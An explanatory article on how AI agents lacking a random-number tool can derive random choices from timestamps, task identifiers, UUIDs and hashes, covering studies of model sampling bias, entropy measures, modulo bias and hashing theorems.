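# Timestamps, Task Identifiers and Hashes as Seeds for Random Choices by AI Agents

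## Why an agent would take a seed from its prompt

A language model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions, calls tools and acts on the results. Some of its tasks require a random choice, and an agent without a random-number source has to find a substitute. One substitute is to calculate the choice from a context-derived seed, which is a starting value derived from the input, such as the time of the request, a task number or a hash of the text.

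An agent might guard four servers, A, B, C and D, and be able to inspect only one per request. An attacker has watched its past inspections and will strike one server. The attack succeeds unless the agent inspects that server. The agent's instructions require it to select each server with equal probability but provide no tool that returns random numbers.

The agent does best to inspect all four servers with equal probability. If it inspects a given server on a share p of requests, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the attacker does best to strike the server with the smallest p. The four shares add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4, and the attacker can always succeed with probability at least 75%. The agent can hold the attacker to 75% only by inspecting all four servers equally often. A plan that assigns a probability to each action, instead of picking one,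 is called a mixed strategy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives random tax audits and unannounced shop sales as everyday examples. Taxpayers who knew the audit schedule could time their cheating to avoid being caught.

### The dice inside a model call

The agent works from its context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, the request, documents and tool results. Each run of the model is a copy, and copies may run side by side, fork from one conversation, or follow one another without shared memory. A patrol agent that starts afresh on each request is a series of copies, each with no memory of what the others inspected.

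A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and selects one token. This selection is called token sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, explains that the software may sample with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, model, context, settings and numerical environment, the run repeats token for token.

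Token sampling already provides randomness in each model call, so the patrol agent could use it to choose by answering with a single letter. That would work if the model gave the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each.

### What happens when a model picks directly

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. Their prompt described the four servers, told the model to select each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit its choices, and asked for one letter. They sent it to each of three Gemini models in 1,024 independent calls. Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1% (about one call). An attacker who strikes the server inspected least often would succeed 99.9% of the time against this model and Gemini-3.5 Flash, and 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash.

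Gu and colleagues computed these rates from the models' choices, without a live attacker. A real attacker would first have to learn the pattern, but could do so quickly from Gemini-3.1 Pro's choices. After seeing a few dozen inspections, nearly all of B and C, the attacker could guess that A or D is a good target, and attacking either one succeeds more than 99% of the time. The models understood the task. Strong models can work out that uniform inspection is optimal, but then fail to carry it out.

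Other tests show that the fault arises before token sampling begins. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. For 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. When told not to answer 42, it favoured 37. Five other models also had favourite numbers. The usual remedy for repetitive output is to raise the temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities before the software samples a token. On some of the tasks, however, the model's scores favoured one answer over the next most likely one by odds of more than a million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the provider's limit is 2.

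Training seems to make models worse at random sampling. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between requested and actual frequencies, from 0 (perfect match) to 1, in OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage. The distance was 0.236 before the model was trained to follow instructions, and it grew at every later stage, to 0.442. Untuned models also sampled poorly, but less so. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related trend in chat and creative writing, where the variety that comes from token sampling tends to shrink as models become more capable. Waiting for a better model may therefore not solve the problem.

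The failure also extends beyond lists of letters and numbers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 448 sampling tasks, including dice-like word problems, list shuffling and programs with random output. A model passed a task if a statistical test on 100 of its answers did not reject the correct distribution. No model passed as many as 40% of the tasks.

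The newest evidence, from November 2026, supports the same conclusion. Foster told Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Whenever the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna chose the other in 6 of 960 answers. So when told to choose a letter two times in three, the models chose it almost every time. Showing the models their earlier choices did not make the new ones random either. The study also included three open models, and in this test five of the six came close to equal totals when told to choose each letter equally often. But they switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who had seen the last choice could usually predict the next.

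### Using a random number is easier than inventing one

Foster then gave the same models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. For the three commercial models, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3. Because the samples were small, even perfect execution would have shown a gap of about 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues got a similar result by putting a random number in the prompt, which all but the smallest models they tested could convert into a uniform choice. When they asked models to invent the seed as well, the bias returned as a preference for certain seeds.

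Models can therefore use a random value that they cannot produce. The patrol agent would do best with a proper random-number tool, and any agent that has one should use it. But some agents have no such tool, and some have one that does not work properly. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the models called Python's random-number function. The results still repeated across runs, probably because the execution environment started from the same hidden seed each time. Explicitly telling the models to set a fresh seed, for example from the current time, fixed this for those that followed the instruction.

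An agent that has to look elsewhere for a seed will find several in its context, such as a timestamp, a ticket number or the wording of the request, and can read them with no extra work. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models used the current time to make "random" picks.

The improvised procedure has three steps. The agent first selects a seed. It then uses arithmetic to turn the seed into a number in a fixed range, a step called extraction. Finally, it applies a decision rule, which assigns each number in the range to an action. The resulting action is called the draw.

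Suppose the patrol request carries the identifier K7Q2, and the agent uses it as its seed. The standard ASCII code represents these four characters as the numbers 75, 55, 81 and 50, which add up to 261. There are four servers, so the agent divides 261 by 4 and keeps the remainder, which is 1. Programmers write this operation as 261 mod 4. Under the rule "0 means A, 1 means B, 2 means C, 3 means D", the agent inspects server B.

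The sum of character codes is a crude hash function. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a text of any length into a value of limited size, and always turns the same text into the same value. Better hash functions scatter similar texts widely, but this sum can leave them close together. The next identifier in the series, K7Q3, gives 262, remainder 2 and server C, and K7Q4 gives server D. A model may not be able to do the arithmetic reliably without running code.

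Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, showed that the last two steps can work well with a different kind of seed. They told models to write a random string and then derive a choice from it. When the options were equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 tended to sum the character codes and take a remainder, as in the example above. With this instruction, the choice frequencies of the strongest models came close to those of a pseudo-random generator. Supplying a fresh random string from outside also helped. The variety in these seeds came from the model's own writing or an external source of randomness, whereas the value of an identifier like K7Q2 may depend only on the request before it.

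### A model looking for something to count

Models sometimes come up with the procedure without being told to. In an early example, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) simply asked six models for a random number in seven languages. One was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about half of the cases, it planned in that reasoning to take a word and count its letters or add up their positions in the alphabet. In about 30%, it considered the date or time. In one trace, it took the time as 3:14:23 PM, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and kept the remainder, 3. The steps were correct, but the model ran on a local machine without internet access and had no clock to read, so it had made up the time, which starts with the same three digits as pi.

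Coronado-Blázquez reproduces in full a longer trace, in which a model asked in Spanish for a number from 1 to 100 goes through more than thirty candidates. It considers the minutes on a clock, page numbers, a shoe size, the keys of a piano and the sum of the digits of a date. It claims that the sentence about the quick brown fox has 43 letters, but the sentence has 35 letters, or 43 characters with spaces. Then it starts to spell out its own prompt, "Dame un número aleatorio entre 1 y 100", letter by letter, but gives up because the count would take too long. It finally settles on 43, which it had at one point justified as the sum of 17 and 26, two numbers that supposedly came up earlier.

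All this effort produced little randomness. On the range from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 mostly answered 3, as the other models did. This was partly because the model rarely followed a method to the end. It dropped one candidate after another, often without a reason, and the number it returned often differed from the one it had reached in its reasoning.

If the model had finished counting the Spanish sentence, it would have got 27. That number comes from the context rather than from the model's own bias towards 42. But every copy that counts the same sentence correctly also gets 27, and so does anyone who has seen the prompt. Here the wording of the request is a shared field, a part of the context that is the same for all copies. A ticket number that differs from copy to copy is a private field, and a seed taken from it may lead the copies to different servers, or by chance to the same one.

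Choosing this way raises three questions. Do copies of the agent get independent draws? When do they make the same choice, whether or not anyone wants them to? How well can someone who knows the input, such as the attacker in the server case, predict what the agent will do?

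## What timestamps, identifiers and text offer as seeds

A seed can be unique, evenly distributed or hard to guess, and it can have any of these properties without the others. It is unique if no two requests have the same value. It is evenly distributed if every value in its range occurs equally often in the long run. It is hard to guess if someone who has not seen the value is unlikely to name it.

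Ticket numbers that count upwards are unique and evenly distributed. Any four consecutive tickets give each remainder after division by 4 exactly once, so a patrol agent that chooses among four servers by remainder inspects them equally often. But anyone who has seen ticket 5000 knows that 5001 comes next. A random 32-bit number is much harder to predict, since a guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, but among 80,000 such numbers a repeat is more likely than not.

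Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker (2005), in *Randomness Requirements for Security*, a guide for internet engineers, warn that statistical tests cannot show whether a sequence is predictable. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a constant key produces output that does very well in such tests, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. Die rolls stored as text do badly because the character codes for the digits 1 to 6 share most of their bits, even though nobody can predict the next roll.

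An agent that divides survey respondents into two groups may need only an even split, but the patrol agent also needs a seed that the attacker cannot guess.

### Two measures of entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is. If the possible values of a seed have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the two common formulas are:

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Min-entropy: H_min = −log₂ (max pᵢ)

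Shannon entropy and min-entropy are both measured in bits. When 2ⁿ values are equally likely, both equal n, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a uniform choice among four servers has 2. When some values are more likely than others, min-entropy is lower because it depends only on the most likely value, while Shannon entropy averages over all of them.

Shannon entropy can be much higher than min-entropy. Eastlake and colleagues imagine a generator of 128-bit keys that returns zero half the time and a random key otherwise. An attacker who tries zero is right half the time, so the min-entropy is 1 bit, but the Shannon entropy is about 65 bits (they put it at 64), which makes a search look hopeless. When Gemini-3.1 Pro chose servers directly, it picked C in 70.0% of calls, and its choices had a Shannon entropy of 0.91 bits and a min-entropy of 0.51.

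Min-entropy suits an agent's draw better because an adversary in games and decisions normally has only one chance to use a guess, as Eastlake and colleagues note. A password thief, by contrast, can try millions of guesses. The US standards agency NIST also uses min-entropy in its standards for random bits.

A draw needs far less entropy than a cryptographic key. To give each of four servers a 25% chance, a seed needs at least 2 bits of min-entropy. With less, some seed value has a probability above 25%, and so does the server it selects. Even 2 bits or more does not guarantee an even choice, because five equally likely values, for example, have 2.3 bits but cannot be divided into four equal groups.

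The probabilities in both formulas depend on what the observer knows. The time of a request may have a good deal of entropy for a stranger but has none for the person who sent it. A figure in bits therefore means little without a specified observer.

### What a hash changes

The hash of a date is just as easy to guess as the date, even though it looks much more random. Since equal inputs give equal hashes, 3,600 possible times give at most 3,600 possible hashes, and an observer who knows the function can list them all. The most likely hash is at least as probable as the most likely time, so hashing cannot raise the min-entropy, and it can lower it if several inputs give the same hash. In an example from Eastlake and colleagues, a generator produces 128-bit keys from an 8-bit seed, so an attacker has to search only 256 keys instead of 2¹²⁸.

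Hashing is still useful for gathering uncertainty that is spread thinly across a long input. Here too, min-entropy sets the limit, which is easy to overestimate. Eastlake and colleagues take a 308-bit string in which each bit has a 99% chance of being 0, and propose to hash it and keep 5 bits, which they expect to be unbiased. But the string is all zeros with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁸, or 4.5%, so one of the 32 possible results must come up at least 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% in an even distribution.

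An agent might also hash several fields together, but their entropies add up only if the fields are independent. For example, two clocks that agree to within a few seconds are each equally likely to show an odd or even minute at a random moment, but they almost always match, so the second adds little entropy. A timestamp likewise adds little to an identifier that already contains the time.

### The usual fields in numbers

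The following table gives the min-entropy of common fields, assuming that all values the observer cannot rule out are equally likely. A UUID is a long identifier that software generates to label a record, and UUID versions differ in how they generate its bits.

| Field | What the observer knows | Possible values | Min-entropy in bits | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | the day | 1 | 0 | no |
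| Time to the second | the hour | 3,600 | 11.8 | no |
| Time to the second, job starts on the minute | the hour and the schedule | 60 | 5.9 | no |
| Time to the microsecond | the hour | 3.6 billion | 31.7 | usually |
| Time to the microsecond, clock advances in milliseconds | the hour and the clock | 3.6 million | 21.8 | less often |
| Sequential task number | the previous number | 1 | 0 | yes |
| UUID version 4 | the version | 2¹²² | 122 | in practice |
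| UUID version 7 | the millisecond | up to 2⁷⁴ | up to 74 | in practice |
| Hash of the user's text | the text | 1 | 0 | no, if texts repeat |

By these figures, a timestamp precise to the second is more than enough for the patrol agent if the attacker knows only the hour. Of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, exactly 900 leave each remainder when divided by 4. The problem is the assumption that all 3,600 seconds are equally likely.

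### Times that are less varied than they look

Automated jobs tend to start on the minute or on the hour. Suppose a scheduler sends the patrol request at the start of a randomly chosen minute. The seed still has 5.9 bits of entropy for an observer who knows the hour, but the agent's choice may use none of them. Many systems write the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. At the start of a minute, that number is a multiple of 60 and therefore of 4, so its remainder when divided by 4 is always 0 and the agent always inspects server A.

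Small delays in start time add little randomness. If nine runs in ten start at second 00 and the rest at second 01, the seconds field has a min-entropy of 0.15 bits, although it can take 60 values.

Clocks can also be coarser than the timestamps they produce. Eastlake and colleagues report that one computer may count in microseconds while another configuration of the "same" system always returns the same final digits. On some systems, two readings in quick succession give the same value. On others, extra code detects the repeat and adds one, so the readings differ but are just as predictable. If a clock advances only in milliseconds but prints six decimal places, the last three are always 000. The count of microseconds is then a multiple of 1,000 and therefore divisible by 4, so the agent again picks server A.

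The date is the weakest of the time fields because it stays the same all day. Operators often put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. If the agent adds up the digits of 2026-12-05, it gets 18, remainder 2 and server C for every request until midnight. The next day's sum is 19, which gives server D. Such a seed may be good enough for a once-a-day choice that nobody wants to predict. For a patrol, it is worse than the models' own biased choices, which at least vary between requests. A more precise timestamp has the same weakness if the software writes it only once, at the start of a long conversation, and the agent keeps reusing it.

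### Identifiers

Serial numbers also have structure. Eastlake and colleagues point out that parts of a hardware serial number may take only a few values, or may be predictable from the approximate date of manufacture. Task numbers have an even simpler structure, since each is one more than the last.

Running the task number through a pseudo-random generator does not always hide this. In one test, Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and the code of a simple generator, and told them to work out the result without tools. The generator multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. A second division fits the result to the desired range. They used seeds such as the sample's index plus a constant, which is much like a ticket number.

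On the digits 0 to 9, this worked very well by the usual standard. The totals for Qwen3-8B and Gemini-2.5 Pro were so close to even that the statistical test returned a p-value of 1.00, a better fit than nearly any random sample would give. With four options, however, the choices follow the order of the tickets. Both constants leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the calculation reduces to (seed + 1) mod 4, and tickets 1000, 1001 and 1002 lead to servers B, C and D. The draws are perfectly even, but anyone who has seen two or three of them can predict the next.

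UUIDs can be much better seeds. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the current internet specification, defines them as 128-bit values, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) in five groups. The first digit of the third group is the version number, so an agent can tell from the text which kind it has.

A version 4 UUID has 122 bits of random or pseudo-random data and six bits that mark the version and layout. One example in the specification is 919108f7-52d1-4320-9bac-f847db4148a8, where the 4 at the start of "4320" is the version. An agent that used only that digit would always get the same seed, but almost any other part of the identifier would work.

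The 122-bit figure assumes a good source of randomness. A program that starts its generator from a 32-bit seed can produce at most 2³² different first identifiers, however long they are. Davis and colleagues recommend a cryptographically secure generator but allow exceptions where none is available. They also tell developers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess. A model cannot determine how the software generated a UUID that appears in its context.

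A version 7 UUID begins with the time in milliseconds, which takes up 48 bits. Another 74 bits may all be random, or they may include a finer fraction of the time and a counter that keeps identifiers in order. The quality of the seed therefore depends heavily on which part the agent reads. In the example 017F22E2-79B0-7CC3-98C4-DC0C0C07398F, the first twelve digits encode a moment on 22 February 2022. The first eight change only once every 65.5 seconds, so an agent that shortened the identifier to "017F22E2" would use the same seed for every request within that interval. The last group would normally be a far better choice, as it usually holds random data.

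Version 5 looks just as random but contains no randomness. It is a hash of a name, and Davis and colleagues require the same name in the same namespace to give the same identifier every time. In the namespace for domain names, www.example.com always becomes 2ed6657d-e927-568b-95e1-2665a8aea6a2. If the patrol system labelled its requests this way from the customer's name, each customer's requests would always go to the same server.

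### The user's text

A hash of the request has at most as much entropy as the request itself. The request has none for the person who wrote it, but a long message in free prose may have plenty for someone who has not read it. Eastlake and colleagues estimate that human language has no more than 2 or 3 bits of entropy per character. Those figures are averages and apply only if the observer has no copy of the source.

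Text from a public source is much easier to guess for an adversary who has a copy of that source. For example, a program might take 32 characters, which occupy 256 bits, from a random place in a large public archive of messages. An adversary who has the archive needs to find only the starting point, which has a little over two dozen bits of uncertainty, rather than the 64 bits the text would seem to hold at 2 bits per character.

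Requests to an agent can be much less varied than the texts in an archive. If they come from a form with 20 standard wordings, the hash has at most 4.3 bits of min-entropy, and if one wording accounts for half of all requests, it has 1 bit. If a program sends "Choose a server to inspect" each time, the hash has none. Adding a random identifier to the text gives the hash the identifier's entropy.

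### Seeding from the clock in a sandbox

An agent that can run code does not need a timestamp in its context, because a program can read the clock itself. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5 Flash, Gemini-2.5 Pro and Gemini-3.0 Pro to return a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9, and ran the models' code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing programs. The models' Python programs kept repeating their outputs, and the remedy was to have the programs read the clock.

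The programs typically set no seed. This is good practice on an ordinary computer, where Python then takes a fresh seed from the operating system. But the sandbox keeps no state between calls, so if it also sets a fixed seed, every program starts from the same state and gets the same first number. UUID generators can fail in a similar way. Davis and colleagues advise reseeding when a running process splits in two, because otherwise both copies continue from the same state.

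The models differed in how well they followed the added one-sentence instruction to set a fresh seed. Gemini-3.0 Pro reliably wrote `random.seed(time.time())`, and its digits were close to uniform. The two Gemini-2.5 models sometimes left the line out, and their results stayed biased to varying degrees. The outcome depended on whether the model followed the instruction, which took no difficult reasoning. Without the instruction, the models did not use the clock as a seed.

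The test measured how evenly the digits were distributed, not how hard they were to guess. An observer who knows roughly when the code ran has a limited number of timestamps to try. Gu and colleagues expect the bias to return when many calls run almost at once, because calls with the same timestamp get the same seed. They suggest giving the model a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so it wouldn't need a new seed each time.

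A model that makes up its own seed has no such source, and it tends to pick certain seeds, which limits the entropy of the result. If a model chose the seed 42 in 70% of runs, the result would have at most 0.51 bits of min-entropy, no matter which generator used the seed.

Two of the responses that Gu and colleagues published show the kind of seed that models choose. Asked for a random letter, Qwen3-14B used the middle-square method, an early pseudo-random technique that squares a number and keeps the middle digits. It chose 1234 as its seed, squared it correctly to 1,522,756, took 2275 as the middle digits and arrived at the letter m. The standard method pads the square to eight digits, 01522756, and takes 5227, which would have given the letter a. Qwen3-32B, asked for 1,024 random digits, wrote a Python program that it could not run and set the seed to 42. In a code comment, it gave the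 reason as reproducibility. Programmers normally fix a seed for this reason, so that they get the same numbers on every run.

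## How a model turns a string into a choice

After finding a seed, an agent has to convert it into a number and use that number to choose an action. If the agent cannot run code, it does the arithmetic in its written reasoning, one operation at a time, so the method has to be simple.

### Four extraction methods

The quickest method is to check whether the last digit is odd or even. Ticket 48213 ends in an odd digit and gives option 2, while ticket 48214 gives option 1. Half of the ten digits are even, so each option is equally likely if all last digits are equally common. But the method uses no other part of the seed, so it fails if the last digit never changes, as in timestamps that always end in 000.

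An agent can use the whole string by adding up its character codes. For "K9m", the ASCII codes are 75, 57 and 109, and their sum is 241. With three equally likely options, numbered from 0, the agent calculates 241 mod 3 = 1 and picks the second option. Unequal probabilities, such as 30/70, need a finer range, so the agent calculates 241 mod 100 = 41. Under the rule "0 to 29 means option 1, 30 to 99 means option 2", it picks option 2. The agent should fix this rule before it works out the number, since otherwise it can choose a rule that favours the option it prefers.

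A range of 100 cannot represent every target exactly, so three equal shares become 33, 33 and 34. Misaki and Akiba prove that cutting a range into blocks adds only this rounding error, which a large enough range makes arbitrarily small.

A sum ignores the order of the characters, so "K9m" and "9Km" both give 241. A polynomial rolling hash takes the order into account. It starts at 0 and, for each character, multiplies the running value by a fixed base, adds the character's code and keeps the remainder. With base 31 and remainders after division by 100, "K9m" works out as follows:

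- K: 0 × 31 + 75 = 75
- 9: 75 × 31 + 57 = 2,382, remainder 82
- m: 82 × 31 + 109 = 2,651, remainder 51

The result is 51, which means option 2 under the 30/70 rule. "9Km" gives 11, which means option 1.

Some bases undo this advantage. The number 31 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 5 or 10, so if the agent divides by one of these numbers at each step, the multiplication has no effect and the agent gets the plain sum again. Base 256 is worse for the patrol agent, which chooses among four servers. Because 256 is a multiple of 4, only the last character affects the choice, and all identifiers that end in "2" lead to server C. Dividing by a large prime such as 1,000,000,007 at each step, and by the number of options only at the end, helps if the string is long enough for the running value to exceed the prime.

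The agent can also work through a pseudo-random generator by hand. In a response that Gu and colleagues published, Gemini-2.5 Pro did this without error, using seed 1000 and the generator described in the previous section. It multiplied 1,103,515,245 by 1,000 and added 12,345 to get 1,103,515,257,345. It then divided by 2³¹ and kept the remainder, 1,856,145,921. To get a digit from 0 to 9, it divided that number by 10 and again kept the remainder, 1.

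When DeepSeek-R1 is left to choose a method, it adapts the method to the task. Misaki and Akiba had another model classify 1,200 of its responses, half for equally likely options and half for options with unequal probabilities. R1 tended to use the sum when the options were equally likely. When they were not, it often used a rolling hash, scaled the result to a fraction between 0 and 1, and compared that fraction with thresholds.

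Two of its published calculations, both with correct results, show how much work this takes. For a fair coin, R1 wrote a 32-character string and counted the odd character codes, which gives the same parity as adding up all the codes. There were 13, so it answered "tails". For a 30/70 coin, it put a 31-character string through a rolling hash with base 256, taking remainders after division by 100. The last remainder was 29, which is under the limit of 30, so R1 answered "heads".

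A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would scatter similar strings much better, but it takes 64 rounds of operations on 32-bit numbers. If a model without tools gives a SHA-256 value after a line or two of reasoning, it has almost certainly made the value up.

### When the remainders are uneven

Taking a remainder can distort the probabilities even if the seed is perfectly random, an effect programmers call modulo bias. Suppose the seed is one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and all 256 values are equally likely. After division by 100, each remainder from 0 to 55 comes from three values (7, 107 and 207 all give 7), but each remainder from 56 to 99 comes from only two. The 30 remainders below 30 account for 90 of the 256 values, so option 1 gets 90/256 = 35.2% instead of 30%.

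The patrol agent would inspect some servers more often than others if it divided the last digit of a ticket number by 4 and used the remainder to choose a server. The digits 0, 4 and 8 lead to server A, and 1, 5 and 9 lead to B, but C and D get only two digits each. The agent would inspect C and D 20% of the time each, so an attacker who knew this could target either one and succeed in 80% of attacks instead of 75%.

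The agent can remove the bias exactly by rejection, which means discarding any byte from 200 to 255 and taking another. The remaining 200 values divide evenly among the 100 remainders. This takes 1.28 bytes on average. An agent with a fixed seed can take the next byte from the seed. In a version 4 UUID that begins 919108f7, the first two hexadecimal digits, 91, represent 145, which leaves a remainder of 45 and selects option 2. If the UUID began with f7, which represents 247, the agent would skip that pair and read the next one.

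A larger starting range also works well enough. With a random 32-bit number, the probability of a remainder below 30 exceeds 30% by less than one in a billion. But a long number does not help if it has only a few possible values.

### Why sums of biased characters even out

Models write some characters more often than others, so their strings are not uniformly random. Misaki and Akiba prove that a sum can still be almost uniformly distributed. They measure unevenness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between a 75/25 coin and a fair one is 0.25.

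Suppose each character in a string has a 75% chance of having an odd code, independent of the others. The sum of two codes is even if both are odd or both are even, which has a probability of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. This is 12.5 percentage points from 50%, compared with 25 points for a single character. A third character halves the gap to 6.25 points, and each further character halves it again.

The theorem extends this to any prime number of options M. If the characters are independent and the remainder of character i is at distance dᵢ from uniform, then:

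distance of the sum from uniform ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

With two options and ten characters at distance 0.25, this is ½ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0005, so the probability of each side of the coin is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%.

The proof treats the sum as a random walk around a circle with M positions, where each character is a step forward whose length is its code. Fourier analysis breaks the unevenness on the circle into waves. Each independent character multiplies the height of every wave by at most 2dᵢ, so the waves shrink quickly if these factors are below 1.

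If the factors are not below 1, a longer string may not help. A string of only even digits has only even character codes, so their sum is even at any length. A patrol agent that chose a server by the remainder after dividing this sum by 4 would never inspect server B or D. Misaki and Akiba's general version of the theorem, which covers numbers that are not prime, such as 4, requires the characters to be well mixed for every divisor, here both 2 and 4.

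The assumption that characters are independent is also questionable, because a language model chooses each character based on the earlier ones. Misaki and Akiba tested it on 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the characters were close to independent, at least in pairs. They divided the character codes by 2 or by 9 and compared how often pairs of remainders occurred with how often they would occur if the characters were independent. For neighbouring characters, the distance between the observed and expected frequencies was 0.016 when dividing by 2 and 0.065 when dividing by 9.

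The bound describes the underlying probabilities, and Misaki and Akiba add a second term for the noise in a finite sample. For 100 draws from two equally likely options, this term allows the observed share to be off by up to 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bias left after ten characters is almost 300 times smaller, which is too small to detect in a sample of that size.

### The leftover hash lemma

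Another theorem by Misaki and Akiba doesn't require the string's characters to be independent, but it does require a hash function chosen at random. It relies on the leftover hash lemma, a 1989 result that cryptographers use to get nearly uniform bits from an imperfect source.

The lemma applies to a 2-universal family of hash functions. This means that for any two different seeds, at most a share 1/M of the functions in the family give both the same output, where M is the number of possible outputs. If someone picks a function from the family at random, independently of the seed, and the seed has k bits of min-entropy, then:

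average distance of the output from uniform ≤ ½ √(M / 2ᵏ)

With four servers, the distance is at most 3.1 percentage points for a 10-bit seed and 0.1 percentage points for a 20-bit seed. Every two extra bits halve the limit.

Two independent requests can produce the same output in only two ways. Either their seeds are equal, which has probability at most 1/2ᵏ, or their seeds differ but the function maps them to the same output, which has probability at most 1/M. The outputs therefore match with probability at most 1/M + 1/2ᵏ. Uniform outputs match with probability exactly 1/M, and any other distribution produces more matches, so if the probability of a match is close to 1/M, the outputs must be close to uniform.

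This offers a way to rescue the scheduler from the previous section, whose timestamps were all multiples of 4 and always led to server A. Let x be the number of seconds since the start of the hour, which can be 0, 60, 120 and so on up to 3,540. A common 2-universal family has the form:

h(x) = ((a × x + b) mod p) mod 4

Here p is a prime larger than any x, and a and b are random numbers below p, with a above 0. With p = 3,607, a = 1,009 and b = 77, the first five minutes of the hour lead to servers B, B, C, D and A. Over all 60 minutes, A comes up 14 times, B 16, and C and D 15 each. For a seed with 60 equally likely values, the lemma guarantees only that the average distance is at most 0.13, but the distance for this function is less than 0.02. An attacker who knows the function and the minute can still calculate the server.

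To apply the lemma to strings from a language model, Misaki and Akiba assume that every character in the alphabet has at least a minimum probability, whatever came before. Then each character adds some entropy, and the choice's distance from uniform shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. In the strings from DeepSeek-R1, which used 167 different characters, the rarest successors of a given character often had about a tenth of the probability they would have in a uniform string. If that is the minimum, a choice among four options is within 0.9 percentage points of even with a 45-character string, but only within 8 with a 24-character string. Actual choices are probably much closer to even, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every character.

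According to Misaki and Akiba, one hash function can serve for all requests, and choosing it is simple enough for a model. But models fail at tasks like choosing the numbers a and b at random. A developer can avoid this problem by fixing both numbers in the instructions.

Both theorems describe how often each option comes up over many different strings. They don't make the result for a single fixed string random. The character codes of "K9m" always sum to 241, and even the best hash function gives the same output for that string every time.

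### Five models against a generator

Misaki and Akiba tested whether models can carry out the procedure when they write the string themselves. They gave each model the same choices with and without the instruction to write a random string first, and the model reasoned before answering in both cases. For each choice, they collected ten sets of 100 answers. They also took samples of the same size from a pseudo-random generator.

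The table shows three of the five tasks. In the nine-option task, the target was 36% for one option and 8% for each of the others. The scores are Jensen-Shannon divergences multiplied by 1,000, so they range from 0, when the observed frequencies match the target exactly, to 693.

| Model | Fair coin, direct | Fair coin, string | 30/70 coin, direct | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, direct | Nine options, string |
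|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 4.4 | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.3 | 0.9 | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Pseudo-random generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

A score of 117.3 on the 30/70 coin means that the model always gave the more likely answer. GPT-4o did so all 1,000 times, across ten sets. With a string, its score fell to 9.6. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning before they answer, came close to the generator. A few scores are better than the generator's, but with samples of 100 this is luck. DeepSeek-V3 still scored three times as high as the generator on nine options, so the method does not make every model reliable.

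Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. Over matches of 100 games, the model's average score with the string method was close to zero, so it won about as often as it lost. It did worse when told to randomise without a string. The programs could see all past moves but not the strings, so the test does not show how well the method would work against an opponent who knows the seed.

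Small models benefited less from the string method, and some got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's score on the fair coin worsened from 20.8 to 106.7. Qwen3-4B got worse on the fair coin and on an even choice among three options, but improved on the unequal choices. A version of the 4B model with extra training in reasoning improved on all five tasks, so size alone does not determine whether a model can use the method.

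### Strings supplied from outside

A context-derived seed comes from outside the model, so it matters whether models can use a string they did not write. Misaki and Akiba tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on choices among 2 to 64 common English words. They put either the same string in every prompt or a new one each time.

Fresh strings brought the choices closer to the target probabilities. When those probabilities were unequal, however, strings that the model wrote itself worked better, probably because it picked a length and character type it could handle easily. If the model applies one method correctly to a fixed string, it gets the same remainder every time and so makes the same choice. Any variety in the answers with a fixed string must therefore come from the model changing its method or making mistakes.

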